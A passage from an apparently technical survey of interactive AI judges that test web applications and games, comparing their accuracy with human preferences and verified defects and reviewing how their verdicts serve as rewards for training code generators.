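The absolute scores are less impressive. If half the runs in a set succeeded, a judge that passes all of them has an F1 of 67. GPT-5 mini scored below that without tools and only moderately above it with them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them, although Shi and colleagues write that their interactive judges beat the best static ones. Using a stronger model can therefore help as much as giving the judge access to the environment.

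More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 with medium reasoning effort and 73.8 with high effort. Giving DeepSeek more turns with the tools improved its verdicts, especially when the original limit was low.

### Altered states, lost evidence and changing websites

Many mail programs mark a message as read when someone opens it. If the task was to leave a message unread, a judge that opens the message to check can change its status, and a second check would then find a failure that the first check caused.

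Cui and colleagues reduce this risk by telling VAGEN to use only actions that read information and having a language model help enforce the rule. This lets them run several checks in a row without restoring the system. Accuracy was only slightly lower without the restriction, so the judge probably changed little that mattered. But an instruction can't stop a mistaken shell command from deleting a file. The researchers recommend a sandbox with limited permissions.

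ProRe's reasoner discards claims about anything the acting model changed, such as a file it saved by accident. If the reasoner recognises the mistake, this keeps it from affecting the verdict, but doesn't restore the file.

Checking a copy of the environment is safer, but copies can be hard to make because snapshots of a virtual machine take time and storage. Shi and colleagues instead rebuild the final state by repeating the agent's recorded actions in a separate environment. Of the office tasks, they kept only those that reached the same final state each time. Repeating actions on a live service can repeat their effects, such as ordering a second book from a real shop.

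Evidence can also disappear before the judge looks. A confirmation message may last three seconds, and a deleted item leaves nothing to inspect. In one of Dai and colleagues' tasks, the agent must delete duplicate expenses but keep one of each, and the probing task is to verify that the list contains no duplicates. An agent that deleted every expense would pass that probe, so the judge also needs to know what the list contained before the run. ProRe's instructions call for a claim about the earlier state, which is possible only if the agent's trace shows that state.

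Live websites can change without the agent or the judge doing anything. Prices change, products sell out, and a site may block the judge after letting the agent in. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed runs by their trained agent and attributed 51 to access problems and other faults in the environment, and nine to unclear tasks or the judge.

If an agent correctly reports the cheapest charger at 10:00 and the price rises at 10:30, a judge that visits the shop at 11:00 could wrongly fail the agent. The agent's own screenshot of the price would be better evidence than the live page. *AJ-Bench* largely avoids this problem by excluding highly time-sensitive searches, such as shopping and travel, so its scores may be too optimistic for a judge that has to check prices or bookings.

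## Accuracy against human preferences and verified defects

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with people's choices between two applications, or with features that people have confirmed as working or broken. A judge can correctly identify a defect but still mispredict which application a user prefers, because the user may choose the faulty one.

### Expert preferences in WebDevJudge

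Li and colleagues built WebDevJudge in 2025, using models available then. They started from 10,501 requests on a public website where users compared two models' applications and voted. They removed duplicates, requests that were unclear or barely interactive, and applications that didn't run, which left 1,713 pairs. They sampled 700 of these and kept 654.

Expert labels replaced the users' votes because the votes seemed too subjective. On a sample of 100 pairs, two experts agreed with the original votes only 53.0 percent of the time and with each other 65.0 percent of the time. Without ties, the figures were 77.4 and 91.3 percent, so when the experts disagreed with each other, it was mostly about whether to call a tie.

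To make the labels more consistent, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric tree for each request. Each tree has branches for the user's intention, the static elements and the dynamic behaviour, with an average of 29.9 checkable items per tree. Using the trees, the experts agreed on 89.7 percent of a sample from the final set. They preferred the first application in 269 pairs and the second in 276, and called 109 pairs ties.

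The interactive judge has three parts. A planner turns the rubric tree into checks, an executor carries them out in the running application, and a summarizer calculates a pass rate for each branch and combines them into a score. The executor is UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised for operating graphical interfaces. It gets 5 steps for a simple interaction and 15 for a complex one. The judge scores each application separately and picks the one with the higher score.

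The static judges are general language models that read the source code. Those that accept images also get a screenshot of the starting page.

| Judge | Method | Agreement with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive, with UI-TARS-1.5 | Scores each application separately | 60.6% |
| Best static judge | Scores each application separately | 63.9% |
| Best static judge, GPT-4.1 | Compares both applications | 70.3% |
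| Human | Compares both applications | 84.6% |

Always choosing the second application would give 42.2 percent agreement. The comparison in the first two rows slightly overstates the interactive judge's relative accuracy, because the static judges in the table graded applications on five-point scales. When they used the rubric trees instead, GPT-4.1 reached 65.0 percent agreement and DeepSeek-V3 reached 66.3 percent. With the same rubrics, reading the code therefore gave agreement 4 to 6 percentage points higher than operating the application.

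Li and colleagues didn't have the interactive judge compare two applications directly, so the 70.3 percent figure doesn't measure the value of interaction. Pairwise comparison raised the static judges' agreement by more than 8 points on average, and it might have helped the interactive judge too.

### Accumulated errors and different wording

Li and colleagues attribute the interactive judge's result to errors that accumulate across its parts. In a hypothetical case, a check is well designed 95 percent of the time, the executor carries it out correctly 85 percent of the time, and it reads the result correctly 95 percent of the time. If any mistake spoils the verdict, about 77 percent of verdicts are sound (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95), which makes the judge less reliable than any of its parts.

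The researchers found faults in both planning and execution. Some plans were too general to distinguish two applications, while others were so specific that a harmless difference counted as a failure. The executor sometimes couldn't navigate the page or misread what had happened. Since static judges did better with the same rubric trees, execution probably explains much of the gap, although UI-TARS-1.5 also had no access to the source code.

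Static and interactive judges both had trouble with functional equivalence, where an application meets a requirement in a different way. One rubric required a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", and the page had a row labelled "Presentation" that served the same purpose. A human evaluator accepted it, but both judges rejected it, even though their instructions told them to accept different wording. More clicking wouldn't have helped, because the interactive judge had already found the right element.

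AppEvalPilot, the judge from *You Don't Know Until You Click*, has a similar design and reached 92 percent accuracy on individual tests. The two results are consistent because predicting a preference also requires deciding which tests matter most.

### False passes and false fails

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a judge passes tasks that can't be completed or fails tasks that can. To separate these mistakes, Li and colleagues created WebDevJudge-Unit, a set of 502 small tasks in applications built for 105 requests. One task is to click a "Market" tab and check that a list of cryptocurrencies appears. Annotators tried every task in the running application and found that 279 could be completed and 223 couldn't. The most common causes of failure were controls that did nothing (35.9 percent) and missing elements (30.9 percent).

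The number of mistakes in each direction follows from the published precision and recall:

| Judge | Evidence | False passes | False fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source code | 97 of 223 (43%) | 28 of 279 (10%) | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Source code | 114 of 223 (51%) | 18 of 279 (6%) | 73.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Interaction | 42 of 223 (19%) | 83 of 279 (30%) | 75.1% |

GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS-1.5 each made 125 mistakes, mostly false passes for GPT-4.1 and mostly false fails for UI-TARS-1.5. A model reading the code could usually find the part meant to perform the task but couldn't determine whether it worked. The interactive judge often failed to complete a task that a person could complete, and then attributed the failure to the application.

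The reference labels also contain errors. About 8 percent of the tasks labelled as impossible were themselves faulty. In one, the expected result of scrolling through a chat was that the user would be logged out.

Li and colleagues also combined the two kinds of judge. The static judge decided the items about intention and static elements, and an item about dynamic behaviour passed if either judge passed it. This raised agreement on the preference pairs from 65.0 to 66.2 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3 to 67.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

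The same rule could be harmful in a training reward. If the mistakes of GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS-1.5 were independent, passing a feature whenever either judge passed it would cut false fails to 3 percent of working features but pass 54 percent of broken ones. Requiring both judges to pass it would pass 8 percent of broken features but fail 37 percent of working ones.

### User votes and newer models

Chi and colleagues tested interactive judging on 6,858 pairs of websites that users compared on Code Arena in July 2026. The pairs cover seven categories, the largest being games (1,288 pairs) and brand websites (1,246). According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, Code Arena shows users a live preview of each application with its source code and logs every file the model creates or edits.

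The judge received both applications' source code and chose the one it expected the user to prefer. The researchers then added a screenshot of each starting page, and finally a trace of up to 30 actions by a computer-use agent. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, with an agent that looked at the screen before each action.

| Evidence | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Source code | 65.6% |
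| Source code and screenshot | 67.6% |
| Source code, screenshot and interaction | 69.1% |

More than half of the total gain comes from the screenshot, which a static judge can use too. Interaction adds 1.5 points, or about 100 of the 6,858 pairs. This second gain is statistically significant, but a judge without the trace would be right almost as often.

GPT 5.6 Luna, the other judge model, showed no significant overall gain from a screenshot or from interaction. Chi and colleagues suspect that Luna is good at reading code and poor at using images, because its agreement fell when they added even one screenshot. Luna had also operated the websites to produce the traces that helped Gemini, which suggests that a model can collect useful evidence without being able to use it.

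The benefit also depends on the type of application. The researchers compared interaction against code and a screenshot in each of the seven categories, using the two language models and two versions of a trained reward model. Interaction was significantly better in 14 of the 28 comparisons, significantly worse in one, and not clearly different in 13. Simulations gained the most, by an average of 2.8 points, followed by games with 1.7. Even Luna improved significantly on simulations. A screenshot of the starting page shows little of how a simulation behaves, but it often shows most of a brand website's content.

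No judge could be expected to reach 100 percent on this test, because users vote for personal reasons and sometimes miss faults. The experts who re-labelled the WebDevJudge sample tried both applications and agreed with the original user's choice 77.4 percent of the time, excluding ties. This is only a rough comparison, not an upper limit for the newer set, because the votes came from a different period and were filtered differently. Still, it suggests that a judge at 69 percent is closer to a careful human than it seems when compared with 100 percent.

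### Trained reward models and the quality of the trace

Chi and colleagues report two pairs of accuracy figures for their reward model with 9 billion parameters. In their introduction, accuracy rises from 68.2 to 70.2 percent with interaction. In their detailed results, it is 70.8 percent with interaction and 69.7 percent for a model that reads the full source code. They trained the reward model in two versions, one given as much source code as fits and one given only the main file, App.tsx. The figures in the introduction probably come from the version given only the main file.

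On that reading, interaction adds 2.0 points when the model is given one file and 1.1 points when it is given the full source. The smaller gain with the full source is plausible because a trace adds less when the judge already has more information about the application. Both versions did slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash with interaction.

A reward model that received no source code reached 69.0 percent accuracy with traces from an agent that looked at the application before each action. Developers could therefore train such a model on applications whose code they can't access. Removing the code reduced accuracy more when the traces came from one-shot planning or random actions.

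In another experiment, the researchers took one reward model trained on each kind of trace, without source code, and tested it on all three kinds:

| Model trained on traces from | Tested on random actions | Tested on one-shot plans | Tested on iterative use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 67.95% | 68.05% | 68.85% |
| One-shot plans | 67.72% | 69.03% | 68.67% |
| Iterative use | 67.29% | 68.39% | 70.07% |

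Each row comes from a single selected model, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The model trained on random actions improved when given better traces, while the one trained on iterative traces lost 2.8 points when given random ones. A developer who can't run an iterative agent on all the training data could still benefit from using one during evaluation.

On games, switching from random to iterative traces raised the three models' agreement by 2.4 to 5.1 points. But on websites based on a reference design, the model trained on random traces scored 1.7 points lower with iterative traces.

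The first column is the most relevant to the generator that Chi and colleagues trained with random actions. Agreement in that column is only 67 to 68 percent, though that figure includes games.

In a separate study of games, the quality of the agent mattered more than the size of the reward model. Interaction raised agreement by 1.4 to 1.6 points over code alone for reward models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Tripling the model's size from 9 to 27 billion parameters had a similar effect, raising agreement by about 1.2 points.

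When Chi and colleagues replaced the traces from GPT 5.4 Mini with traces from Qwen3.5-27B, agreement fell by 2.7 to 3.1 points, to below that of the reward models that saw only code. Adding a poor trace can therefore reduce agreement. The researchers attribute the drop to the weaker agent. Part of it may also have occurred because the reward models had trained only on Mini's way of operating games. They might have adapted to Qwen's with more training.

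In tests on games without source code, higher resolution raised agreement only when the judge saw a video of the session. Agreement rose from 68.3 to 69.3 percent with video but stayed between 64.9 and 65.3 percent at every screenshot resolution. The screenshot of the first screen evidently lacked information that appeared on later screens.

### Why the two sets of results aren't comparable

It would be easy to put WebDevJudge's 60.6 percent beside the newer 69.1 percent and conclude that interactive judges improved by 8.5 points in a year. The tests differ in too many ways for that:

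| | WebDevJudge | Chi and colleagues' preference test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Experts guided by rubric trees | Votes by website users |
| Ties | 109 of 654 pairs | Removed |
| Interactive judge's method | Scores each application separately | Compares both applications |
| Agent | UI-TARS-1.5 | GPT 5.6 Luna |
| Source code | Withheld from the interactive judge | Supplied with the trace |

WebDevJudge is harder than the newer set because it includes ties. A judge that always picks the better application but never calls a tie can score at most 83.3 percent on WebDevJudge, compared with 100 percent on the newer set. Always choosing the same side scores about 42 percent on WebDevJudge and 50 percent on the newer set.

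The method of comparison may matter even more than interaction. In WebDevJudge, pairwise comparison produced an average gain of more than 8 points, which is larger than any gain from interaction in either study.

The two studies also use source code differently, so they measure different things. Li and colleagues tested whether an agent operating the application could replace a model reading its code, and in 2025 it couldn't. Chi and colleagues mostly tested whether an interaction trace could improve the verdict of a judge that already had the code. Their results support using interaction in addition to code. Results from their reward model without code suggest that a better agent can also come close to replacing the code, at least for predicting votes.

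### Broken features in games

Preferences don't establish whether a particular feature works. To measure that, Chi and colleagues collected 67 conversations from June 2026 in which users asked an agent to build a game and then asked for changes. The resulting set covers 222 versions of the games and has 412 requirements, of which 323 are labelled as broken and 89 as working.

GPT 5.6 Luna derived the broken requirements from users' complaints and linked each one to the version the user had been playing. If the user later confirmed a fix or never mentioned the problem again, Luna labelled the requirement as working in the later version. A person checked Luna's work in both steps.

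The "working" labels are less certain than the "broken" ones, since a user may stop complaining because they have given up. Every working requirement had been broken before, so the set doesn't show how judges treat features that worked from the start.

The interactive judge received the source code, the running game and the list of requirements. One agent operated the game and gave the verdicts in a single session. The static judge was an agent that could inspect the code but not play the game. With the strongest model, GPT 5.6 Sol, the interactive judge did better on broken features:

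| Requirement | Number | Interactive judge correct | Static judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 323 | 71.1% | 63.0% |
| Working | 89 | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Average of the two rates | – | 81.6% | 77.0% |
| Share of all 412 correct | 412 | about 75.6% | about 69% |

The headline figures of 81.6 and 77.0 percent weight broken and working requirements equally, although broken ones are more than three times as common. When they are weighted by their actual proportions, both judges score lower, and the gap between the judges grows from 4.6 to about 6.6 points.

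Equal weighting is still a reasonable choice. A judge that called everything broken would be right about 78.4 percent of the 412 requirements, more than either judge in the table, but would score only 50 percent with equal weights. With equal weights on WebDevJudge-Unit, the interactive judge, UI-TARS-1.5, also scores higher than GPT-4.1, at 75.7 percent compared with 73.2 percent.

The difference on working features is one requirement out of 89. The evidence that the interactive judge has an advantage is much stronger for broken features, where it found about 26 more. However, each list contained either only broken or only working requirements, and one version could have as many as 19 requirements. Verdicts on the same game probably weren't independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 323.

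Stronger models found more faults. The interactive judge recognised 65.2 percent of the broken requirements with Luna, 68.0 percent with the mid-sized GPT 5.6 Terra, and 71.1 percent with Sol. If the static judge's 63.0 percent also comes from Sol, as the comparison implies, Luna judging the running game did slightly better than Sol judging only the code.

In WebDevJudge-Unit, the interactive judge erred more often on working features, wrongly failing 30 percent of them while passing 19 percent of broken ones. The judge here erred more often on broken features, missing 28.9 percent of them and failing to confirm 7.9 percent of working ones. Some of these may be "unverifiable" verdicts.

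The tasks probably explain part of the reversal. An agent that can't find the "Market" tab has an obvious failure to report. A game in which the player sometimes falls through a platform may run normally for a whole session, and a judge that sees no fault can easily conclude that none exists. Sol also had the source code and is a much newer model than UI-TARS-1.5. Interactive judges don't always lean towards false fails, so a developer has to measure the balance of false passes and false fails for the applications being judged.

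### Finding faults without a list

Chi and colleagues also tested requirement discovery, in which the judge gets the game and its code but no list of requirements, and has to work out which ones the game breaks. They found this still challenging for both the interactive and the static judge.

This difficulty is consistent with Kong and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.1 found about twice as many defects with a human checklist as with its own. An instruction to check whether Mario defeats a Goomba by jumping on it gives the judge a place to go and a result to check. Without the checklist, the judge must identify this behaviour as worth testing, produce it, and recognise that the result is wrong.

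User complaints are also an incomplete reference for this task. They can show whether a judge found the faults that users reported, but if the judge reports a different fault, somebody has to check the game again to tell whether it is a new defect or a false fail.

### Reaching, triggering and detecting a defect

The *GUITestScape* benchmark makes it possible to locate the point where an agent misses a defect. It contains 508 known defects from public bug reports on 61 Android applications. About half are display defects, such as garbled text, and the rest are interaction defects, such as a button that does nothing. An agent gets a navigation task that leads near a defect without mentioning the defect or the expected behaviour.

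To find an interaction defect, the agent must reach the relevant part of the application, trigger the fault and report it as a defect. In the to-do application, it reaches the right state by saving an item, triggers the fault by reloading the page, and detects it by recognising that the application lost the item. If it sees the empty list and assumes that it forgot to click Save, it has triggered the fault without detecting it.

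Display defects are visible once the agent reaches the right screen, so they count as triggered at that point. The table shows the share of all defects that remain at each stage after one attempt.

| Agent | Reached | Triggered | Detected | Detected among those triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 88.5% | 57.0% | 64% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 94.9% | 86.4% | 54.5% | 63% |
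| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.6% | 82.3% | 47.4% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.9% | 75.6% | 45.3% | 60% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 68.1% | 54.9% | 7.5% | 14% |

Of every 100 defects, the best agent never reaches 4.5, reaches but doesn't trigger 7, and triggers but doesn't recognise 31.5. More steps or better clicking could recover at most the first two groups. UI-TARS-1.5-7B has more trouble navigating, but most of its misses are also defects it triggers and doesn't recognise.

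Unexpected results of longer tasks were especially hard to detect. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 triggered 74.7 percent of these defects but reported 45.6 percent. In one example, an agent sets a news page's language to Chinese. The language button switches from "EN" to "ZH", but the headlines and menus remain in English. The button makes the change look successful, as the green message does in the to-do application.

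The stronger agents' defect reports were less often false. The published recall and F1 imply that about 89 percent of the defects Claude Code reported were real, compared with 79 percent for Opus 5.5 on its own and 26 percent for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

The coding-agent software around the model helped prevent some of these mistakes. On its own, Opus 5.5 reported a page that was still loading as a display defect, while Claude Code waited and looked again. Opus 5.5 also clicked the wrong post and reported a navigation fault, whereas Claude Code with the same model repeated the click and found that navigation worked. Agents also made the opposite mistake of taking real defects for their own errors, which leads them to pass faulty software.

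These figures depend on GUIJudge, the automated evaluator that assigned each run to the three stages. It first finds the part of the trace relevant to the defect, then checks it with one procedure for display faults and another for interaction faults. Measured against human labels, it recognised 97.1 percent of successful detections. Without the first step, it recognised 76.9 percent, because a judge can easily miss the decisive moment in a long trace, even when the agent has recorded clear evidence of the defect.

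The researchers then built GUIJudge's checking procedures into three agents. The share of defects they detected rose from 7.5 to 57.0 percent for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, from 36.4 to 61.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 40.6 to 71.0 percent for Seed-1.8. UI-TARS had triggered only 54.9 percent of the defects in the original test, so the new runs must have differed in other ways too. Even so, an agent that operates software reasonably well can apparently become a much better judge when a separate component examines what it finds.

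### Agreement between repeated runs

No known study measures how often an interactive judge gives the same verdict when it tests an unchanged application twice. The available results provide only indirect evidence.

*GUITestScape* compares one attempt with three, counting a defect as found if any of the three attempts finds it. Allowing three attempts raised detection F1 by an average of 16.7 points for general models, 12.2 for coding agents and 6.6 for models specialised for operating interfaces. An agent therefore seems to miss a fair number of defects in one session that it would find in another.

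Different models reading the same trace agree more often. When the researchers ran GUIJudge with four models, each pair agreed on 91 to 96 percent of verdicts. Static judges also change some verdicts when the applications stay the same. In WebDevJudge, swapping the order of the two applications left 83 to 90 percent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model and the instructions.

The missing measurement matters for training because random and systematic misses have different effects. Suppose eight rollouts produce the same broken game, and the judge misses faults at the 28.9 percent rate found for Sol. If the misses vary randomly between sessions, about two of the eight games pass. GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, although the games are identical. If the judge misses this fault every time, all eight pass and the verdicts provide no signal for fixing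 it.

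## What training on interactive rewards has achieved

The model that wrote an application can use an interactive judge's findings as feedback to repair it. Training the model with those findings as a reward instead changes its weights, so its later applications should need fewer repairs.

For the to-do list, the judge's feedback could be "The item disappears after a reload", which might help the coding model find the mismatched storage name. That feedback helps with only this application, and the judge has to run again for the next one. A reward is a single number that doesn't identify the fault, but after training on enough rollouts, the coding model may stop making that kind of mistake, even when no judge is running.

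### WebGen-Agent's repair loop

*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the same judge for both purposes. The system builds a website in up to 20 steps. At each step, a coding model writes or edits files, and the harness installs the required packages and starts the website. If this causes an error, the coding model receives the error message and tries again. Otherwise, the harness takes a screenshot of the landing page, and a separate vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, describes it, suggests improvements and grades the website's appearance from 0 to 5.

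The coding model then decides whether to keep working on the appearance. Once it accepts the page, it turns the user's request into test instructions, and a computer-use agent follows them on the live website. The test produces suggested fixes and a grade from 1 (almost everything fails) to 5 (everything works). The loop ends when the website passes the test or the step limit is reached.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a website to manage food donations. The first version gets 3 for appearance, so the coding model adds icons. The second gets 5 for appearance but only 1 for function, because the agent runs into a blank page. After the coding model adds error handling, the third version gets 5 for appearance and 3 for function. The agent can now reach the application form, but the form reveals its required fields one at a time.

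Repairs can also break the code, so after five consecutive steps with errors, the system restores the code and the conversation to the best earlier step. At the end, it delivers the code from the best step instead of the last one. It ranks steps by their grade for function, breaking ties first by the grade for appearance and then by choosing the later step.

Lu and colleagues measured each part's contribution on WebGen-Bench, a benchmark with 101 website requests and 647 tests. A passed test counts as 1 and a partly passed one as 0.5. The final scores match those they report for DeepSeek-V3 as the coding model.

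| Parts of the loop | Accuracy | Appearance (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages only | 45.9% | 3.0 |
| Plus screenshot feedback | 46.6% | 3.6 |
| Plus computer-use test | 49.9% | 3.4 |
| Plus backtracking | 51.2% | 3.7 |
| Plus choice of the best step | 52.6% | 3.8 |

Adding the computer-use test raised accuracy the most, by 3.3 points, but slightly worsened the websites' appearance until WebGen-Agent could undo bad edits. DeepSeek-V3 had scored 20.8 percent with Bolt.diy, another website-building system. WebGen-Agent already had about four fifths of its advantage over Bolt.diy with error messages alone and no model viewing the pages.

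### Step-GRPO

Lu and colleagues then used the grades to train two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned each on about 700 of DeepSeek-V3's runs through the loop. For reinforcement learning, they had the model attempt each of 500 website requests five times.

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. That is a crude signal here, because one attempt can contain a bad first draft, a useful repair and an edit that breaks the menu. Step-GRPO gives each step its own reward, the sum of its two grades:

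r(step) = appearance grade + function grade

The advantage formula is the same as in GRPO, but the mean and standard deviation are computed over all steps of all five attempts at the request. Lu and colleagues also left out the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A step that never reaches the computer-use test gets a function score of 0.

*DeepSeekMath* had introduced another way to reward steps, in which a step's advantage is the sum of its own normalised reward and those of all later steps. Lu and colleagues rejected this because each grade already describes the website as it is after the current step. The table below compares the two methods. Attempt 1 starts with the three published versions of the food-donation website. Its fourth step and attempt 2 are invented.

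| Step | Appearance + function | Reward | Advantage in Step-GRPO | Advantage with later steps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1, step 1 | 3 + 0 | 3 | −1.66 | −0.98 |
| Attempt 1, step 2 | 5 + 1 | 6 | −0.53 | +0.68 |
| Attempt 1, step 3 | 5 + 3 | 8 | +0.23 | +1.21 |
| Attempt 1, step 4 | 5 + 5 | 10 | +0.98 | +0.98 |
| Attempt 2, step 1 | 5 + 5 | 10 | +0.98 | +0.98 |

When a step's reward includes the rewards of later steps, training reinforces the version with the blank page because good repairs followed it. The third step also gets a higher advantage than an attempt that was right the first time. Step-GRPO avoids both problems.

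The grades measure the whole website, including what earlier steps built, so an edit that makes the website worse, lowering its total from 10 to 9, would still be above the group's average, and training would reinforce it. The reward also gives no credit for steps, such as reorganising the code, that prepare for later improvements.

Lu and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

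| Training | Accuracy | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.9% | 3.4 |
| Then GRPO, one reward per attempt | 42.5% | 3.5 |
| Or step rewards with later steps added | 38.7% | 3.5 |
| Or Step-GRPO, appearance grade only | 40.2% | 3.5 |
| Or Step-GRPO, function grade only | 40.4% | 3.4 |
| Or Step-GRPO, both grades | 45.4% | 3.7 |

Imitating DeepSeek-V3 produced 26.5 points of the 33-point gain, and the judge's rewards produced the other 6.5. Part of the gain from imitation came from getting websites to start, which was why 24.3 percent of the model's tests failed before fine-tuning and none did afterward. For Qwen3-8B, the two stages contributed about equally, with imitation raising accuracy from 34.1 to 38.6 percent and the judge's rewards raising it to 43.4 percent.

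The gain from reinforcement learning is probably real, since it appears in both models, but the differences between the variants are less certain. A score based on 647 tests has a standard error of about two points, or more if tests on the same website tend to pass or fail together. Each grade alone added less than two points, too little to tell which was more useful. The two together added a surprising 6.5 points, but the paper doesn't report repeated training runs that would show how much of this was luck.

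Reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's accuracy on the benchmark's functional tests from 23.5 to 30.7 percent and on its tests of displayed data from 48.4 to 56.7 percent, while accuracy on design tests barely changed. A reward for working features should have this effect. The trained model still failed most functional tests.

### How independent the test was

Qwen2.5-VL-32B supplied the feedback and grades during training. It also ran the benchmark's functional tests, as the benchmark's protocol prescribes. If it consistently accepts a certain kind of broken form, training can teach the generator to produce such forms, and the benchmark will count them as working. GPT-4o graded appearance on the benchmark, so the rise in the appearance score from 3.4 to 3.7 doesn't have this problem.

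One experiment suggests that the overlap matters little when the model only supplies feedback. With DeepSeek-V3 writing the code, replacing Qwen with GPT-4o for feedback lowered accuracy from 52.6 to 52.1 percent. The overlap could do more harm in training, but Lu and colleagues didn't repeat the training with a different judge.

Human annotators also checked the grades and considered 90 to 92 percent of the function grades accurate. But they reviewed the judge's grade and the recorded session instead of testing the website themselves, so they could not notice a broken page that the agent had overlooked. Seeing the grade first may also have made them more likely to agree with it.

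It isn't entirely clear which model gave the function grade. It is the coding model in the description of the method, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B in the account of the experiments. If it was the coding model, the generator would have been grading its own work during training.

All the accuracy figures also come from running the models inside the repair loop. The trained 7B model had up to 20 steps and the judge's feedback on each website, so its 45.4 percent accuracy doesn't show how well it builds a website in a single attempt.

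In *InterWebCoder*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training outside the loop. They applied WebGen-Agent's method to Qwen3.5-9B and had the model rebuild web pages from a sequence of screenshots. The trained model scored lower than the untrained one, with 17.7 points against 24.7 on one benchmark and 21.5 against 35.6 on another. They attribute this to the method's dependence on its loop.

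The result comes from researchers promoting a rival method, and it measures rebuilding pages from screenshots, which Lu and colleagues didn't train their models to do. It still suggests that skills learned with a judge in the loop may not transfer. *MM-WebAgent* (2026) lists the same 45.4 percent for the trained 7B model, but the figure was probably copied from the original paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

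### Repairing games with interactive feedback

Chi and colleagues tested the two uses in separate experiments. The repair experiment used the games from their correctness test that had requirements labelled as broken. GPT 5.6 Luna received the broken requirements and had five rounds to fix them, checking its own work after each round. It could play the game to check a repair in one condition and could only inspect the code in the other.

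The stronger GPT 5.6 Sol then judged the results. With interactive feedback, Luna had repaired 75.5 percent of the requirements, compared with 55.4 percent with code-only feedback. Interactive feedback was already ahead after the first round.

The same model made the repairs in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the evidence available for checking them. It doesn't control for compute, because playing a game takes many more model calls than reading its code. A code-only agent allowed the same number of calls might have used them for further attempts. Luna also knew which requirements were broken, so the result doesn't measure fault finding, which Chi and colleagues found much harder.

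A judge that plays the game could favour repairs that another judge approved after playing it. To check this, Chi and colleagues also had Sol judge the repaired games from their code alone, and the interactive version still did better. Luna's claims of success also matched Sol's verdicts more closely when Luna could play the game, which suggests that interaction kept Luna from passing some features that were still broken.

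Sol makes mistakes too. In the earlier test, it failed to recognise 28.9 percent of broken requirements and confirmed 92.1 percent of working ones. If the same rates applied to the repaired games, a true repair rate p would produce a measured rate of

0.921p + 0.289(1 − p)

Solving for p gives about 74 percent with interactive feedback and 42 percent with code-only feedback, so Sol's mistakes could have made the measured difference of 20 points smaller than the real one. But this assumes that Sol misses faults equally often in both groups. One playing judge had already missed the faults left after interactive repair, so they may be harder than usual for another to see.

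### Training without showing the judge any code

Chi and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-9B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. GRPO usually limits increases and decreases in a token's probability to the same percentage. DAPO allows larger increases, which makes it easier for the generator to adopt code it rarely wrote before. Chi and colleagues limited decreases to 20 percent and increases to 28 percent.

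The reward model had learned from human votes and saw only interaction traces, which a program produced by choosing actions at random. For comparison, Chi and colleagues trained a second generator with a reward model that saw only code. Both generators had the same build checks and fixed penalties for failures. The researchers left out games and tested the generators on 600 requests from the other six categories.

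The headline results of the two experiments use different baselines:

| Result | Compared with | Who or what judged | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.5% of requirements repaired, against 55.4% | Same agent with code-only feedback | GPT 5.6 Sol | Only games |
| 88.5% of websites built, against 81.3% | Generator trained on the code-only reward | Build process | None |
| 35.7% less code | Generator trained on the code-only reward | Measured length | None |
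| Win rate 6.7 points higher | Untrained Qwen-3.5-9B | Arena's automated judge | None |

The quality gain in the last row is over the untrained model. Chi and colleagues describe the two trained generators as comparable in quality, and the gains over the code-only reward were in build success and length. The paper's abstract puts all three results in one sentence, which makes the different baselines easy to miss.

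The win rate covers only websites that built and rendered successfully, so Chi and colleagues argue that it understates the benefit. The judge was an internal system, calibrated to Arena's data, that scores websites against automatically generated rubrics. No users voted on the trained model's websites. The researchers estimate that the gain would be worth more than 50 points on Arena's leaderboard. If the 6.7 points mean that the trained model won 56.7 percent of comparisons, the gain is about 47 points on the usual Elo scale, so the estimate is plausible.

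The difference in build success is about 43 of the 600 websites, too many for the choice of test requests to explain. However, Chi and colleagues trained each generator only once, and a different random seed might have given a larger or smaller difference.

Interaction may also not have caused the improvement in build success, since neither reward model ever received a failed build. Shorter code may simply contain fewer errors. The fixed penalties could also have had more effect in one run than in the other, because their effect depends on the range of the reward model's scores, which the paper doesn't give.

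Chi and colleagues also did not train a generator on a reward model that saw only a screenshot, so some of the benefit could come from seeing the page rather than clicking on it. Lu and colleagues' comparison and *WebUIProof* are more informative on this point because both include training on appearance alone, and adding interaction helped in both.

Despite these doubts, the experiment shows that a crude interactive reward can be useful. With random actions, the reward model predicted human votes only 67 to 68 percent of the time, but the generator still improved on its starting point. Training averages over many comparisons, so mistakes can cancel out if they don't all favour the same fault.

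### Scripted tests as an alternative

Computer-use agents take a lot of compute to run during training. Lu and colleagues needed more than 24 hours on 16 GPUs for 2,500 attempts, although each attempt could include several tests. *WebGen-R1* (2026), which also trains website generators, rules out exploration by computer-use agents as "prohibitively expensive for RL training".

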